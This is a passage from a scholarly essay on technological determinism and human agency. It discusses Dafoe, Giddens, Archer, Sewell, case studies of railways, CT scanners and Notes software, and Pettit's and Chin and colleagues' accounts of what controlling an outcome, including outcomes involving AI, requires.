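In *On Technological Determinism*, Allan Dafoe (2015) argued that both groups of scholars can be right, because a pattern can be absent at one scale and present at another. He compared technology with traffic and with a gas. A researcher in the passenger seat would see a driver choose when to leave, which lane to take and when to brake, but the traffic jam still forms at about the same time every weekday. In a gas, each molecule follows an irregular path that changes with every collision. Yet for a fixed amount of an ideal gas, pressure times volume divided by temperature is constant, so halving the volume at the same temperature doubles the pressure. Somebody who tracked a hundred molecules and found that no two behaved alike would have no evidence against this law.

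These comparisons show that a whole can be regular even when its parts are not, but they give no reason to think that technological change is regular in this way. The gas law holds because the behavior of an enormous number of molecules averages out. The world has only about 200 states, and their ministers can learn about a trend and try to escape it.

Distinguishing two meanings of "macro" helps show what kind of evidence would count. Brey (2003) explains in *Theorizing Modernity and Technology* that people call a subject "macro" either because it is large or because it is abstract. A larger thing contains the smaller one as a part, as a railway system contains stations and a station contains platforms and staff. Being more abstract means being more general, as "bicycle" is more general than "Penny Farthing". Size and abstraction often go together, but not always. "The modern self" is more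 abstract than the protest marches at George W. Bush's inauguration, but it is smaller, since many selves took part in them.

Constructivist case studies succeed against strong determinism because it claims that every technology develops by its own inner logic. If the bicycle did not develop that way, the claim is false. The claim that the industrial countries mechanised their transport, however, describes a large process of which the bicycle was only one small part. It would still be true if the bicycle had ended up with a different frame or different tyres.

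To refute a claim about the overall pattern, a constructivist needs evidence about that pattern. She could look for large societies that had access to the same technology, faced rivals of similar strength, and kept different arrangements for generations without falling behind. She could also try to show that one group's choice changed the overall pattern as well as its local form. Her opponent has to say in advance what the pattern is. The claim about transport, for example, would have been false if a major industrial power had relied on horses and canals until 1950 and prospered. No evidence could refute "societies adopt what suits them", because one can always say afterwards that whatever a society adopted must have suited it.

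### Why the two kinds of study are hard to join

Brey called the connection between the small scale and the large scale one of the great unsolved problems of social science, and he blamed researchers at both scales for making so little progress on it in the study of technology. Writers on modernity tend to discuss "Technology-with-a-capital-T", as if the same statements applied to nuclear reactors and dental drills, and they seldom test their generalisations on specific cases. Researchers who study particular technologies describe the people involved in great detail but treat the surrounding society as background. They can report that certain men liked the high-wheeled bicycle but cannot explain why, because the explanation probably lies in what late Victorian England expected of men. They also tend to overlook infrastructures such as banking and communication networks, which connect people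 who never meet and are best studied on a large scale.

Because size and abstraction are different, Brey distinguished four ways of linking one level to another:

| Link | What the researcher does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Explains a large thing by its parts | Deriving the behaviour of a market from that of buyers and sellers |
| Subsumption | Explains a part by the larger pattern it belongs to | Expecting the bicycle firm Raleigh to diversify its products because industry as a whole was doing so |
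| Specification | Studies a general thing through particular kinds or cases of it | Comparing several kinds of East Asian business network |
| Deduction | Applies knowledge of a general thing to a particular case | Treating a health regulator as a bureaucracy |

Brey's example of a successful link is Paul Rosen's study of mountain bikes. Rosen wanted to connect the constant changes in their design with a theory that manufacturing as a whole had moved away from standardised mass production. He analysed the cycle industry and its advertising at several levels in between, working up from the bicycles and down from the theory until the two met.

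Schelling's model of segregation derives the sorting of a line of people into groups from the moves each person makes. Anyone who thinks technological change has a large-scale direction should likewise explain how the actions of firms, governments and individuals produce that direction.

### Selection by strength

Dafoe argues that competition limits which choices survive. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he accepted the old remark that technology merely opens a door, but added that "it's military economic competition that forces us through." Many groups can ignore a new technology when it first appears. If one group uses it to gain an advantage, the others eventually come under pressure and either adopt it too or lose resources to that group.

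In the 2015 article Dafoe calls this theory military-economic adaptationism. The mechanism depends on three conditions:

1. **Groups differ.** Some firms or states use a technology, or organise themselves around it, in ways that others do not.
2. **The differences affect strength.** Some of these arrangements make a group richer or better at fighting.
3. **Strength affects what lasts.** Stronger groups expand and others copy them, while weaker groups shrink, give up their old arrangements or disappear.

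The third condition fails for a firm with a secure monopoly, which can keep a wasteful method for decades. The second fails for most choices of colour and style. Where all three hold, a method with even a small advantage can spread through an industry if the advantage lasts. Suppose that 1 per cent of an industry uses a new method, that these firms grow 3 per cent a year faster than the rest, and that nobody changes their mind about which method is better. After ten years the new method's share has risen only to about 1.3 per cent, and a researcher who spent that decade in the industry would probably report that firms were free to work as they liked. The share reaches one half after about 155 years, or about 48 years if the advantage is 10 per cent a year.

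Three things follow from the theory. First, over long periods, competing societies should become more alike in the arrangements that affect their strength, even if their people want different things. Second, societies should still have plenty of choice in matters that make little difference to strength, in places sheltered from rivals, and over periods too short for losses to mount up. Constructivists mostly study matters of this kind, so the theory predicts the evidence they have found. Third, the arrangements that spread need not be good for the people who live with them. Farming is a likely example. Judging by their skeletons, many early farmers were shorter and less healthy than the foragers before them, but farming fed many more people on the same land, and farmers took over most of the places where crops would grow.

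Dafoe treats military-economic adaptationism and constructivist theories as special cases of a more general theory, sociotechnical selectionism. Brey reports that constructivists also describe technological change as variation and selection, in which several versions of a design exist and those that fit their social setting survive. Riders' and makers' preferences determined which bicycle designs survived, while in Dafoe's mechanism selection happens through bankruptcy, defeat and the fear of them. How much each kind of selection contributed in a given case is an empirical question.

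### When people select in advance

Few managers keep an old method until it ruins them. They read about firms that failed, watch their rivals' costs, and change their methods while they still can. Dafoe calls this vicarious selection, in which people adopt the goals that succeed under competition before they suffer for lacking them. The psychologist Donald Campbell had earlier described eyesight in similar terms, since an animal that can see a wall does not have to walk into it to find it.

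Vicarious selection makes the effect of competition much harder to see. Suppose that the ten firms deciding whether to replace their reviewers also faced ruin if their costs were too high. After some years, most of the managers still in business would regard replacing reviewers as good management and would teach this to their successors. A sociologist who interviewed them would hear sincere reasons and find no sign of force. She might even find that they had argued about it at length and that some had changed their minds. These findings would be accurate, but any manager who had successfully argued for keeping reviewers would have put her firm at risk, and the interviews would leave out those whose firms had failed.

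These choices are free in the sense that each manager could act otherwise, but competition limits how long a different choice can last and how far it can spread. One can test for this by comparing times or places where competition was stronger with others where it was weaker. Managers' enthusiasm for a method should be greater under stronger competition if they like it because firms without it tend to fail, and about the same in both cases if they simply like it.

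The idea of vicarious selection also risks making Dafoe's theory hard to disprove. If a firm that fails counts as evidence for selection, and a firm that changes in time counts as evidence for vicarious selection, then almost anything confirms the theory. Its defenders therefore need independent evidence that the firm would have suffered if it had not changed. Sometimes it would not have. Managers copy fashions, generals prepare for wars that nobody intends to start, and both may say they have to. In such cases people are responding to their beliefs about competition, and somebody could in principle argue them out of those beliefs.

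### Two centuries of railways, telephones and tractors

The political scientist Helen Milner and the data journalist Sondre Solstad ran roughly this kind of test on states instead of firms. In their 2021 article *Technological Change and the International System*, they tried to explain why many countries adopted many technologies unusually fast in some periods.

Most countries get most of their technology from abroad. In 1995 the seven largest industrialised countries accounted for about 84 per cent of the world's spending on research and development. Most governments are therefore choosing whether to help a foreign technology in or keep it out. People who have invested in the older technology usually want to keep the new one out, and a government can do this for them through import restrictions, monopolies or prohibitive safety standards. Milner and Solstad proposed that governments are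 less willing to do so when it is dangerous to be weak.

They set out the reasoning in a formal model. A government chooses a level of support for a new technology, *s*, between 0 and 1. Firms offer it money or votes to keep *s* low, and consumers offer the same to make it high. (The names are only labels for those who oppose the technology and those who favour it.) The country may then find itself in a dispute with another country, and its prospects are better if *s* is higher. Let *V*(*s*) be the expected payoff from such disputes, and let *f*(*s*) and *c*(*s*) be what the technology itself is worth to firms and to consumers. The government ends up choosing the *s* that maximises

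3*V*(*s*) + *f*(*s*) + *c*(*s*)

*V* counts three times because the government, the firms and the consumers all suffer if their country loses. When power is more evenly spread among countries, a dispute is more likely to be between well-matched opponents who both refuse to back down. Support for the technology then makes more difference to *V*, and the chosen *s* rises. This is partly because the government itself fears losing, and partly because of the lobbies, since firms that dislike the technology now have less to gain from keeping it out. Those firms' policy preferences have changed even though nobody has attacked the country, so the model also contains vicarious selection.

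For the test, Milner and Solstad used data on twenty technologies in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. They measured how much the amount of each technology per person, such as kilometres of railway or number of telephones, grew from year to year. They stopped counting a technology once its use began to fall in the leading country, so that a country would not look backward because its people sent fewer telegrams after getting telephones.

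They measured the concentration of power by each state's average share of six resources: total population, urban population, military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, and energy use. If there are *n* states and state *i* has a share π*ᵢ*, the index is

√[(Σπ*ᵢ*² − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*)]

This measure equals 0 if all states have the same share and 1 if one state has everything. Between 1820 and 2008 it stayed between 0.22 and 0.42.

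Countries adopted technology faster when the index was lower. A fall of one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.24, went with a rise in the average adoption rate from 4.26 to 5.6 per cent a year, which would double a technology's use in about 12 years instead of 16. This difference was larger than those they found for war, civil war or a comparable change in how democratic a country was. When they left out televisions and cash machines, which are of little help in a conflict, the relationship became about 20 per cent stronger. This is evidence for their explanation, because a general boom in trade or invention would not obviously favour trucks over televisions.

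The main regression uses 82,567 observations, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the index has only one value a year for the whole world. That gives fewer than 200 separate readings, and neighbouring years resemble each other. Milner and Solstad therefore also compared yearly world averages, using 188 observations. In that comparison, concentration alone accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation in the speed of adoption. When they added the world's average level of democracy, the estimated effect of concentration fell by about a third, so part of the original relationship may reflect the spread of democracy.

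Cause and effect are also hard to separate here, because technology makes states powerful. Drezner (2019), in *Technological change and international relations*, describes influence in both directions. Milner and Solstad partly addressed this by removing steel and energy from the index, which left the results much the same. They also used a Granger test, which checks whether past values of one series help predict another series better than that series' own past does alone. Changes in concentration helped predict later changes in adoption, but adoption did not help predict concentration. As they note, this establishes an order in time, not a cause, and the two probably affect each other in the long run.

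The history of Sweden's railways comes closer to showing a cause. For more than twenty-five years the Swedish parliament, the Riksdag, debated and rejected state funding for railways. Count Adolf Eugene von Rosen obtained royal permission to build with private money in 1845 and again in 1847, and failed both times. Opponents recalled that an expensive canal had never been profitable, and warned that trains would spread cholera. The Crimean War broke out in October 1853, more than a thousand miles away, and dominated the session that began in November. The Riksdag soon approved large public investments in railways. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later oversaw the financing as minister of finance, compared railways to fortifications. Everyone in the debate already knew that railways had military uses, but defence now seemed more urgent. By the early 1870s Sweden was spending almost 15 per cent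 of government revenue on building railways.

This evidence supports one part of Dafoe's mechanism, that rivalry makes governments more willing to adopt technologies that might strengthen them. The Riksdag acted before Sweden had suffered any loss, as one would expect if selection is mostly vicarious. Milner and Solstad's study does not test the other parts. It does not track whether slow adopters lost wealth or territory, so it cannot show whether the governments' fears were justified. It measures how fast countries adopted existing technologies, and faster adoption does not show that the path of technological development was fixed. For these twenty technologies, the study found no link between concentration and the pace of invention. This result does not challenge the constructivists' account of how designs arise, and it suggests that rivalry among states matters more once a design is available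 to copy.

### Where the pressure gives way

If Milner and Solstad are right, competitive pressure was stronger in some decades than in others, so a government could safely give in to its canal owners in one decade but not in another. Even when the pressure was strongest, the Riksdag could still decide where the lines would run and who would own them. How much choice competition leaves therefore depends on how strong the rivals are, how large an advantage the technology gives, and how long the difference takes to matter.

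A trend that competition has produced can also reverse. Dafoe's example is iron weapons. Bronze contains tin, which is scarce, so good weapons were expensive, and small elites with chariots dominated warfare in much of the ancient Near East. Iron ore is common, so once smiths had learned to work it, a leader could arm large numbers of ordinary men. The historian William McNeill argued that this made warfare more democratic. Rivalry continued, but a different kind of society now had the advantage. An observer in the age of chariots could have correctly attributed aristocratic power to competition and still been wrong to predict more of it. The theory predicts that stronger arrangements will spread, but not which arrangements a future technology will make stronger.

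People also make many of the rules under which they compete. A firm can win customers by cutting its costs because courts enforce its contracts and the police stop rivals from destroying its factory. Patent law determines whether competitors may copy a method, labour law determines which costs a firm may cut, and competition law determines whether firms may agree not to compete. If the rules had forced the makers of fluorescent lamps and the electricity producers to compete for customers instead of negotiating, someone might have gained by selling the efficient lamp. Rules between states are weaker, but governments have sometimes agreed to restrain a technology that each might have gained from.

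In the 2025 interview, Dafoe answered the complaint that talk of inevitability robs people of agency by saying that those who want to shape history need an accurate idea of what is possible. They can then direct their efforts to where the effect will last and avoid places where the structure will fully counteract them. This advice is sound as far as it goes, but the rules of competition are part of the structure too, and some are much easier to change than others. A parliament can rewrite its own patent law, but it cannot end its country's rivalry with others by passing a law. For example, nothing the Riksdag decided in 1853 could have stopped the Crimean War.

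## How outcomes become the conditions of later choices

People's earlier actions create the rules and rivalries that limit later choices, as well as the conditions of everyday work. The first Skolt to buy a snowmobile could still have gathered his reindeer on skis. Once the animals had gone wild, a man on skis would probably have struggled to round them up. Earlier buyers had therefore unintentionally created the conditions under which later herders decided whether to buy a snowmobile.

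In *The Constitution of Society*, the British sociologist Anthony Giddens (1984) built a general theory around loops of this kind. The theory, which he called structuration, explains how people's actions reproduce or change the structures those actions depend on. Giddens objected both to sociologists who explained what people do by the needs or hidden codes of the society around them and to those who wrote as if people could mould society however they liked.

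### Rules, resources and people who know how to go on

Giddens defines structure as rules and resources. A rule is a procedure that people can apply to new cases, whether or not they can put it into words. In an example he takes from Wittgenstein, one person writes down 1, 5, 11, 19, 29, and another works out how to continue. The formula is *n*² + *n* − 1, but someone can continue the series without being able to state the formula, or recite the formula without understanding the series. People can likewise apply most social rules without being able to state them. For example, they know how to take turns in a conversation, though few could write the procedure down. Resources are the means by which people get things done, such as land, raw materials or authority over others.

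People draw on rules and resources when they act, and this keeps those rules and resources in existence. An English speaker follows the grammar to be understood. Each correct sentence also helps keep the grammar in use, without her intending it. Giddens calls this the duality of structure, meaning that structure is both the medium of what people do and an outcome of it. Structure enables people as well as constraining them, since without a grammar the speaker could say very little.

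For Giddens, agency depends on what people can do, whatever they intend. An event is a person's doing if they could have acted differently at any point, and if it would not have happened had they done so. Suppose a practical joker balances a cup so that it will probably spill, and a guest picks it up and spills the coffee. Spilling the coffee was the guest's doing, even though only the joker intended it. Giddens also insists that people who "have no choice" are still acting, unlike someone who blinks when a hand moves near their eyes.

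People also know a great deal about what they are doing, though most of this knowledge is practical and they seldom need to explain it. This knowledge is limited, since people have motives they are unaware of, their actions have consequences they do not intend, and they act under conditions they do not recognise.

### One turn of the loop

Giddens distinguishes three ways in which unintended consequences arise. First, a single act can set off a chain of events, as when someone turns on a light and startles a burglar, who runs into a policeman and spends a year in prison. Second, many separate acts can combine into a pattern. Giddens illustrates this by retelling Schelling's model of segregation with five-pence and ten-pence coins, and calls the result "everyone's doing and no one's". Third, people repeat an action, and its consequences spread to other places and change the conditions under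 which people next act. The people in Schelling's line stop moving once everyone is content, but this third process can continue for generations.

Paul Willis's *Learning to Labour* (1977), a study that Giddens discusses later in his book, describes a case. Willis followed a group of working-class boys in an English industrial town, who called themselves "the lads", through their last two years of school and into work. One turn of the loop went roughly like this:

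1. The lads saw that school qualifications did little for most people like them.
2. They defied their teachers, avoided schoolwork and admired the toughness of men who did manual labour.
3. They left school with few qualifications and took jobs on the shop floor, some of them gladly.
4. Local employers got another group of workers for unskilled jobs, and the next boys grew up in a town where school still seemed to offer them little.

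The lads did not aim at the fourth step and had no reason to think about it. They may well have judged their own prospects more accurately than their teachers did. Their defiance was a free choice, and it helped preserve the conditions that had made it seem sensible.

Giddens rejects explanations that appeal to a social system's needs, such as the claim that these boys went into factories because industry needed unskilled workers. Merton had suggested that a ceremony may persist because it brings the scattered members of a group together. Giddens replied that a group's need for a ceremony explains nothing until somebody shows what leads people to hold one. Likewise, a claim that an economy "needs" something has to be broken down into steps that people have reasons to take.

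People can also discover such a loop and try to alter it. An education ministry might learn why boys leave school early and change what the school offers them. In *Structuration Theory, Empirical Research and Social Critique*, a chapter of the same book, Giddens argues that ordinary people could learn about and use any social mechanism that sociologists can identify. Structuration theory therefore does not support the idea that a process must continue because it has continued so far. But recognising a condition does not remove it. A boy who had read Willis would understand why he was heading for the factory but would still need a job.

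### The same scanner in two hospitals

In *Technology as an Occasion for Structuring* (1986), the organisational researcher Stephen Barley followed this kind of process in two Massachusetts hospitals, which he called Suburban and Urban. In 1982 both hospitals began using the same model of CT scanner, which builds cross-sectional images of the body from X-rays. Barley observed the radiology departments for about a year, starting before the scanners came into use, and recorded how the radiologists, the doctors who interpret the images, dealt with the technologists who ran the machines. With the older equipment, the radiologists generally knew the technologists' work as well as their own and gave the orders.

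At Suburban, some of the technologists had used CT before, but most of the radiologists had not. The radiologists asked the technologists what an image showed or why the machine had stopped, and the technologists tactfully taught their superiors. Both groups found this embarrassing. The radiologists began to stay away from the scanner, and the technologists took over running it day to day.

At Urban, the technologists were new to CT. Radiologists who knew more about it told them what to do, and sometimes reversed orders they had just given. The technologists became hesitant and asked for more instructions, which made them look as if they needed close supervision. By the end of the study, technologists in both departments made more of the decisions than they had at first, but the change was much greater at Suburban.

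Barley called the recurring patterns of exchange "scripts". Talking About Organizations' *Institution and action* describes how these scripts influence people's actions, which in turn change the scripts. Over a few months, technologists at Suburban unintentionally reorganised the department by answering doctors' questions.

The comparison is strong evidence that a machine does not dictate how people organise their work around it, but weaker evidence about why the two hospitals organised theirs differently. The hospitals differed in many ways, and Barley could not rerun the year at Urban with experienced technologists.

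### Six ways to use one program

Wanda Orlikowski (2000) argued in *Using Technology and Constituting Structures* that structure comes into existence only as people use software repeatedly, because software that nobody opens does not structure anyone's work. She disagreed with some researchers who applied structuration theory to technology and held that designers build rules and resources into a machine, which users then take up. Her evidence came from field studies of Notes, a program released in 1989 that combined email with shared databases and tools for building new ones.

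She found six patterns of use at three companies: Iris, which developed the program; a large consulting firm she called Alpha; and a software company she called Zeta.

| Group | Conditions of work | What they did with Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Iris's developers | Five people with little hierarchy | Shared documents and program modules while building Notes itself |
| Alpha's technical staff | No billing of time to clients, and an expectation of mutual help | Solved technical problems together |
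| Most of the Alpha consultants studied | Promotion "up or out", and pressure to bill every hour | Hardly used it |
| Some Alpha managers and senior consultants | The same | Sent memos and files faster than before |
| Zeta's support specialists, at first | Team rewards and a cooperative department | Recorded customers' problems and looked up earlier solutions |
| Zeta's support specialists, later | The same, with managers who welcomed experiments | Offered one another unrequested help and trained newcomers |

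Alpha's chief information officer had bought thousands of copies of Notes because consultants in different offices kept solving the same problems without telling one another. But the consultants won promotion by knowing things their colleagues didn't, and many feared they would lose their advantage if they shared this knowledge. When Orlikowski shadowed half a dozen managers and partners for a few days, they used Notes for an average of two minutes a day, mostly to check for mail. The consultants used it too little to find out whether their fears were mistaken, so they kept hoarding expertise while the firm continued to reward people who had it.

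Managers at Zeta changed how they assessed the fifty specialists, rewarding good records and the reuse of earlier solutions. The database grew from about 4,000 entries in December 1992 to 35,000 two years later, and specialists reported that searching it could resolve up to half of new problems. Specialists who were browsing their colleagues' unsolved cases then began to add suggestions without being asked, which nobody had planned. Previously, they had helped only on request.

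The two firms differed in so many respects that the change in assessment cannot fully explain their different results. The contrast inside Alpha is stronger evidence, because the technical staff and the consultants worked for the same firm and had the same program, though the technical staff knew much more about computers. The cases suggest why an order to adopt a technology may fail to produce the result its buyer wants. Alpha's chief information officer could give everyone Notes, but consultants still had to compete for promotion.

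Orlikowski says that a technology's physical properties limit how people can use it, and that the limits are tighter when it is part of a larger system. She has more freedom, for example, with a personal computer at home than an air traffic controller has with a workstation.

### What the two studies hold constant

Barley and Orlikowski each chose one technology and compared the people who used it. This method is good for finding local differences but shows little about what the groups had in common. Both of Barley's hospitals had bought a scanner, and both ended up leaving more decisions to technologists. Everyone in Orlikowski's table worked in a firm that had put networked computers on its employees' desks. If offices everywhere were moving in that direction, comparing how they used one program would not show whether anybody had chosen the change or could have stopped it.

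Barley later made a similar criticism of the research his own study had helped to start. In *What's Under Construction Here?* (2010), Paul Leonardi and Barley argue that the swing from determinism to constructivism had gone too far. In their view, researchers had repeatedly shown that people shape the effects of technology at work, but had neglected how the shift to computers as a whole was changing the way people work and organise. Leonardi and Barley compare this shift to the industrial revolution, when mechanisation brought large corporations, new occupations and the growth of cities. They want researchers to pay more attention to power, institutions, the material properties of machines, and how dynamics differ between scales.

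### Archer's objection

For Giddens, structure exists only in what people do and in the memories that guide them. The encyclopedia entry *Giddens, Anthony* even says that for him agency and structure are "the same". The British sociologist Margaret Archer attacked this view in *Morphogenesis versus Structuration* (1982) and developed her alternative in *Realist Social Theory* (1995). She argued that if structure and action are two aspects of a single practice, researchers cannot examine how one affects the other, or why people have more room to act in some periods than in others.

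Archer separates structure and agency in time. Each cycle begins with conditions left by earlier people, which give those now living different interests and opportunities. People cooperate and fight under these conditions, and their actions either reproduce or change them. The result is the starting point for the next cycle. Klein and Kleinman take a similar view when they treat the rules of play as external to the people who must act under them at a given moment.

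Her example was the literacy campaign in Cuba after the revolution, in which people who could read taught those who could not. If each literate person teaches one other person a year, a country where 5 per cent can read at the start will reach 10, 20, 40 and 80 per cent, and everybody will be able to read after five years. A country where half can read will need only one year. People in the first country may want literacy just as much and work just as hard, but they need four more years because of what earlier generations did or failed to do.

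The ten firms that replaced their reviewers show how costly such a delay can be. Each was saving $3 million a year and losing $5 million a year to the shortage of senior staff. Suppose all ten now agree to bring the reviewers back, and a new reviewer takes ten years to become senior. Each firm gives up its saving at once but still bears the $5 million cost until the first new reviewers become senior. For ten years it is therefore $3 million a year worse off than if it had done nothing, a total loss of $30 million. After that it is $2 million a year better off, so it needs another fifteen years to break even. The firms can still reverse the outcome, but an agreement that would have paid off at the beginning now takes twenty-five years to do so.

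Giddens can partly reply that his theory also contains a sequence, since consequences return as conditions, and he accepts that structures can extend "beyond the control of any individual actors". He and Archer therefore disagree less than they seem to. But someone who wants to redirect a process already under way needs to know how long the inherited conditions will last and who will bear the burden in the meantime. Archer's scheme starts with these questions, which are easy to overlook in Giddens's. She holds that people can redirect such a process, but only from where their predecessors left it.

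### Sewell on how structures change

Giddens's loop also makes it hard to see why anything ever changes. If structures shape what people do, and what they do reproduces the structures, the lads' grandsons should still be on the same shop floor. The American historian and sociologist William Sewell took up this problem in *A Theory of Structure* (1992). He began by revising the definition. Rules, which he called schemas, exist only in people's minds and habits, but resources such as factories and land really are out there. (Orlikowski sides with Giddens on this point, arguing that a thing becomes a resource only when people use it.) Sewell then gave five reasons why structures change from within:

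- **There are many structures.** Family, church, market and state follow different schemas, and their demands often conflict.
- **People can transfer schemas.** Someone who has learned a procedure in one setting can try it in another.
- **Results are unpredictable.** The same way of farming or fighting can bring riches one year and ruin the next, which alters who has resources and whether people keep faith in the method.
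- **Resources have more than one meaning.** People can interpret the same object in different ways and put it to different uses.
- **Structures overlap.** A factory is a resource for an owner who wants profit, but it also brings workers together and helps them to organise against him.

This gives people more to work with than the bare ability to act otherwise. Consultants at Alpha might learn at a conference how another firm shares its expertise, or join a project where success depends on sharing. Orlikowski cites Sewell for the idea that people who take part in several structures are more likely to see that one of them could be different. But the third reason also applies to reformers, who can start a change without being able to predict where it will end.

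Sewell also thought that some structures are harder to change than others. State structures draw on great resources, but people can see them and fight over them, and sometimes people rewrite a constitution. The rules of a language are so deeply embedded that speakers hardly notice them, but they give few people power over anyone else. Capitalism, in his account, is both deep and powerful. Its basic procedure, turning things into goods for sale, can be applied to almost anything, from cloth to knowledge. Firms and products come and go while the procedure stays the same, so constant change in an economy is poor evidence that anybody has changed its direction.

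### The juggernaut

Giddens's *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990) compares modernity to a juggernaut, a runaway engine of enormous power. People can collectively "drive to some extent", but the engine could escape their control and sometimes veers in directions that nobody foresaw. Giddens expects that people will never fully control its path or speed as long as modern institutions last. He adds that the image is misleading in one way, because modernity is made up of conflicting influences and does not follow a single path.

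Giddens contrasts this picture with that of Marx, who also described modernity as a monster but believed that people could tame it. As Giddens reads him, Marx believed this because he thought people can always bring what they have created under their control. Giddens rejects this reasoning, which is very close to the inference that people control technological change because their choices shape it. He allows that badly designed systems and careless operators cause some of the trouble, but he gives more weight to two causes that better engineering would not remove. The first is that actions in a complex society have consequences that nobody can fully predict. The second is that people act on what they learn about society, which changes the society they learned about.

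Giddens still thought people should try to steer events. He argued that everyone has an interest in reducing the risk of catastrophes such as nuclear war, whatever else divides them, and that social movements, governments, firms and international bodies could all help. He did not expect one authority to run everything, because planned economies had shown that a centre cannot handle all the detailed signals a complex economy depends on. Some things also cannot be undone. Even if governments dismantled every nuclear weapon, people would still know how to build them.

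Readers can therefore quote Giddens on the ability to act otherwise to defend human agency, or on the juggernaut to support fears of drift. The two passages are consistent because the first is about what a person could have done at a given moment, and the second is about where the actions of millions of people lead. In a passage reprinted as *The Individual as Product and Producer*, he denies that either structure or action determines the other, and says that the constraints on people vary between historical periods. His theory identifies what to look for in a particular case, such as who benefits from a loop, who understands it and who has the resources to interrupt it, but it provides no measure of how far "to some extent" reaches. So two people could accept everything in both books and still disagree about whether the Skolts, acting together, could have kept their herds.

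## The difference between influencing an outcome and controlling it

Part of the disagreement about the Skolts is over what counts as control. Their choices affected the herds, which would have fared differently if nobody had bought a snowmobile. Whether the Skolts controlled what happened to the herds depends on what control requires besides making a difference.

In *On the People's Terms* (2012), the political philosopher Philip Pettit holds that a state is legitimate to the extent that the people control the order it imposes on them. To have that control, their influence over the government must push it in a direction they find acceptable. Pettit calls influence without such a direction "wayward". In his chapter *Democratic control*, the influence must also be individualized, unconditioned and efficacious. Roughly, every citizen has a share in it, nobody else can withdraw it at will, and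 it has a real effect.

People can jointly produce an outcome without having any control over it. In a hypothetical country, citizens vote on the tax rate, but a random number generator sets it, using the complete list of ballots as its starting number. Changing one ballot would almost certainly change the rate, so every citizen has equal influence, which nobody can take away. But a voter who wants lower taxes cannot work out which vote would bring them. If the whole country came to want lower taxes, the rate would be as likely to rise as to fall.

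Influence is making a difference to an outcome, whether or not the difference serves anyone's goal. Direction is influence that reliably moves an outcome towards a goal that a person or group has set and can revise. To control an outcome is to have direction over it, and control is always by someone, over something and to some degree. For the people to control a state, Pettit also requires that each citizen have an equal share in the control and that the direction be equally acceptable to them all. The makers of fluorescent lamps and the electricity producers had control over the lamp as defined here, while the public had no control of the kind Pettit requires.

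### What the constructivist evidence supports

People influenced an outcome if it would have been different had they acted differently, and they controlled it if it would have changed to suit them had they wanted something else. Constructivist case studies mostly show influence, for example that different riders, makers and officials would have left us with a different bicycle.

People's choices are sometimes also evidence that a group directed one feature of a technology. Sport cyclists wanted speed, and makers who wanted their custom fitted the tyres that provided it. If these riders had cared more about comfort, air tyres might have been adopted sooner. But this example doesn't show that people direct transport as a whole, or technological change as a whole. Concluding that people control technological change because their choices shape it means inferring direction from influence.

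More studies of the same kind would not close this gap. Even if a researcher in the country with the random tax proved that each of a million ballots had made a difference, she would be no closer to showing that the voters were in charge.

The Skolts had direction over the roundup, since they wanted to do it in a single operation and succeeded. Winner's account gives evidence only that they influenced the size of the herds and the division between rich and poor families. The herds did not respond to what the herders wanted for them, which is the reason to think the herders lacked direction. The bad result does not by itself prove this, because people can also steer towards something they later regret.

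### Setting goals and reaching them

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. The definition is meant for people, companies and states alike. The paper notes that researchers, AI companies and governments warn about losing control to AI without first explaining what control is. Most of these warnings concern a failure to constrain an AI system, whereas the paper starts with what people want to be able to do, such as feed themselves.

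Under this definition, someone whose goal is for the sun to rise does not control the sunrise, because the sun would have risen anyway. A lottery winner does not control the result, because she won by luck and could not do it again. Nobody can be in control of reaching a speed faster than light, because that goal is not plausibly attainable. The goal may be vague, however. A university department that aims at "new insight" can still be in control of reaching it.

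Chin and colleagues use "entity" for whoever sets a goal and "system" for whatever achieves it. The two can overlap. In the Apollo programme, the United States government set the goal of putting a man on the moon, and parts of the same government belonged to the system of up to 400,000 workers that achieved it.

An entity controls a goal if at least one system available to it can reliably achieve that goal. It can therefore control one goal and not another, even when one of them serves the other. For example, a shepherd with a dog can bring a flock to the gate without controlling the path of any one sheep. So controlling an aggregate outcome doesn't require controlling all its parts.

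Chin and colleagues say that an entity needs four things to be in control. Their usual example is an office that somebody wants to keep at 20 degrees, give or take 2.

1. **Setting and resetting goals.** Somebody must be able to choose the temperature, and to choose again when the first choice proves unattainable or unwelcome.
2. **A control loop.** The system repeatedly senses, decides and intervenes. The thermostat measures the room, compares the reading with the setting, and switches the heating on or off. The decision also needs an adequate model of the surroundings, because a rule that ignores how slowly a room warms up will overshoot.
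3. **Requisite variety.** The system must have enough different responses for the disturbances it meets. A weak heater fails in a blizzard, and a thermostat that took one reading a year would fail in any weather. A powerful heater that its installer has set never to run at full strength may fail too, so what a system will do matters as well as what it can do.
4. **Aligned sub-goals.** The parts must not work against the whole. If the office has separate controls for heating and cooling, and somebody sets the heating to 22 degrees and the cooling to 18, both will run all day.

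The requirement of variety comes from the British cybernetician Ross Ashby, who stated it mathematically. Suppose a regulator faces *D* possible disturbances and has *R* possible responses, and that under any single response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. At least one response must then cover *D*/*R* or more of the disturbances, each of which leads to a different outcome, so the number of possible outcomes cannot fall below *D*/*R*. With 12 disturbances and 4 responses, even a perfect regulator leaves at least 3 possible outcomes, and it needs 12 responses to guarantee a single one. A government with few instruments and many kinds of problems faces the same limit, however capable its ministers are.

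Variety and alignment often conflict when the parts are people. A delivery company that lets its drivers choose their own routes will cope better with a closed road, but the drivers can also use this freedom for their own purposes. Although the company doesn't steer the vehicles itself, it sets schedules and offers bonuses, incentives that Chin and colleagues count as interventions in the full sense.

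They accept that nobody has absolute control, but argue that people can lose control without anything else gaining it. For example, courts flooded with AI-generated fake evidence may lose their ability to establish facts, even though the software that produced the fakes has no power over the courts. This fits Winner's account of drift, in which nobody seizes control either.

### Humanity as an entity

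Chin and colleagues apply their framework to individuals, then to organised groups, and finally to humanity, which they say differs from an organised group in kind as well as in size. Humanity has no defined seat of authority, explicit objectives or designed control loop. Its goals emerge from interactions among billions of people through culture, markets and the competition of ideas. Chin and colleagues still define humanity's control as its collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine what future it lives in. People could lose this capacity through many local delegations to AI that are often reasonable individually.

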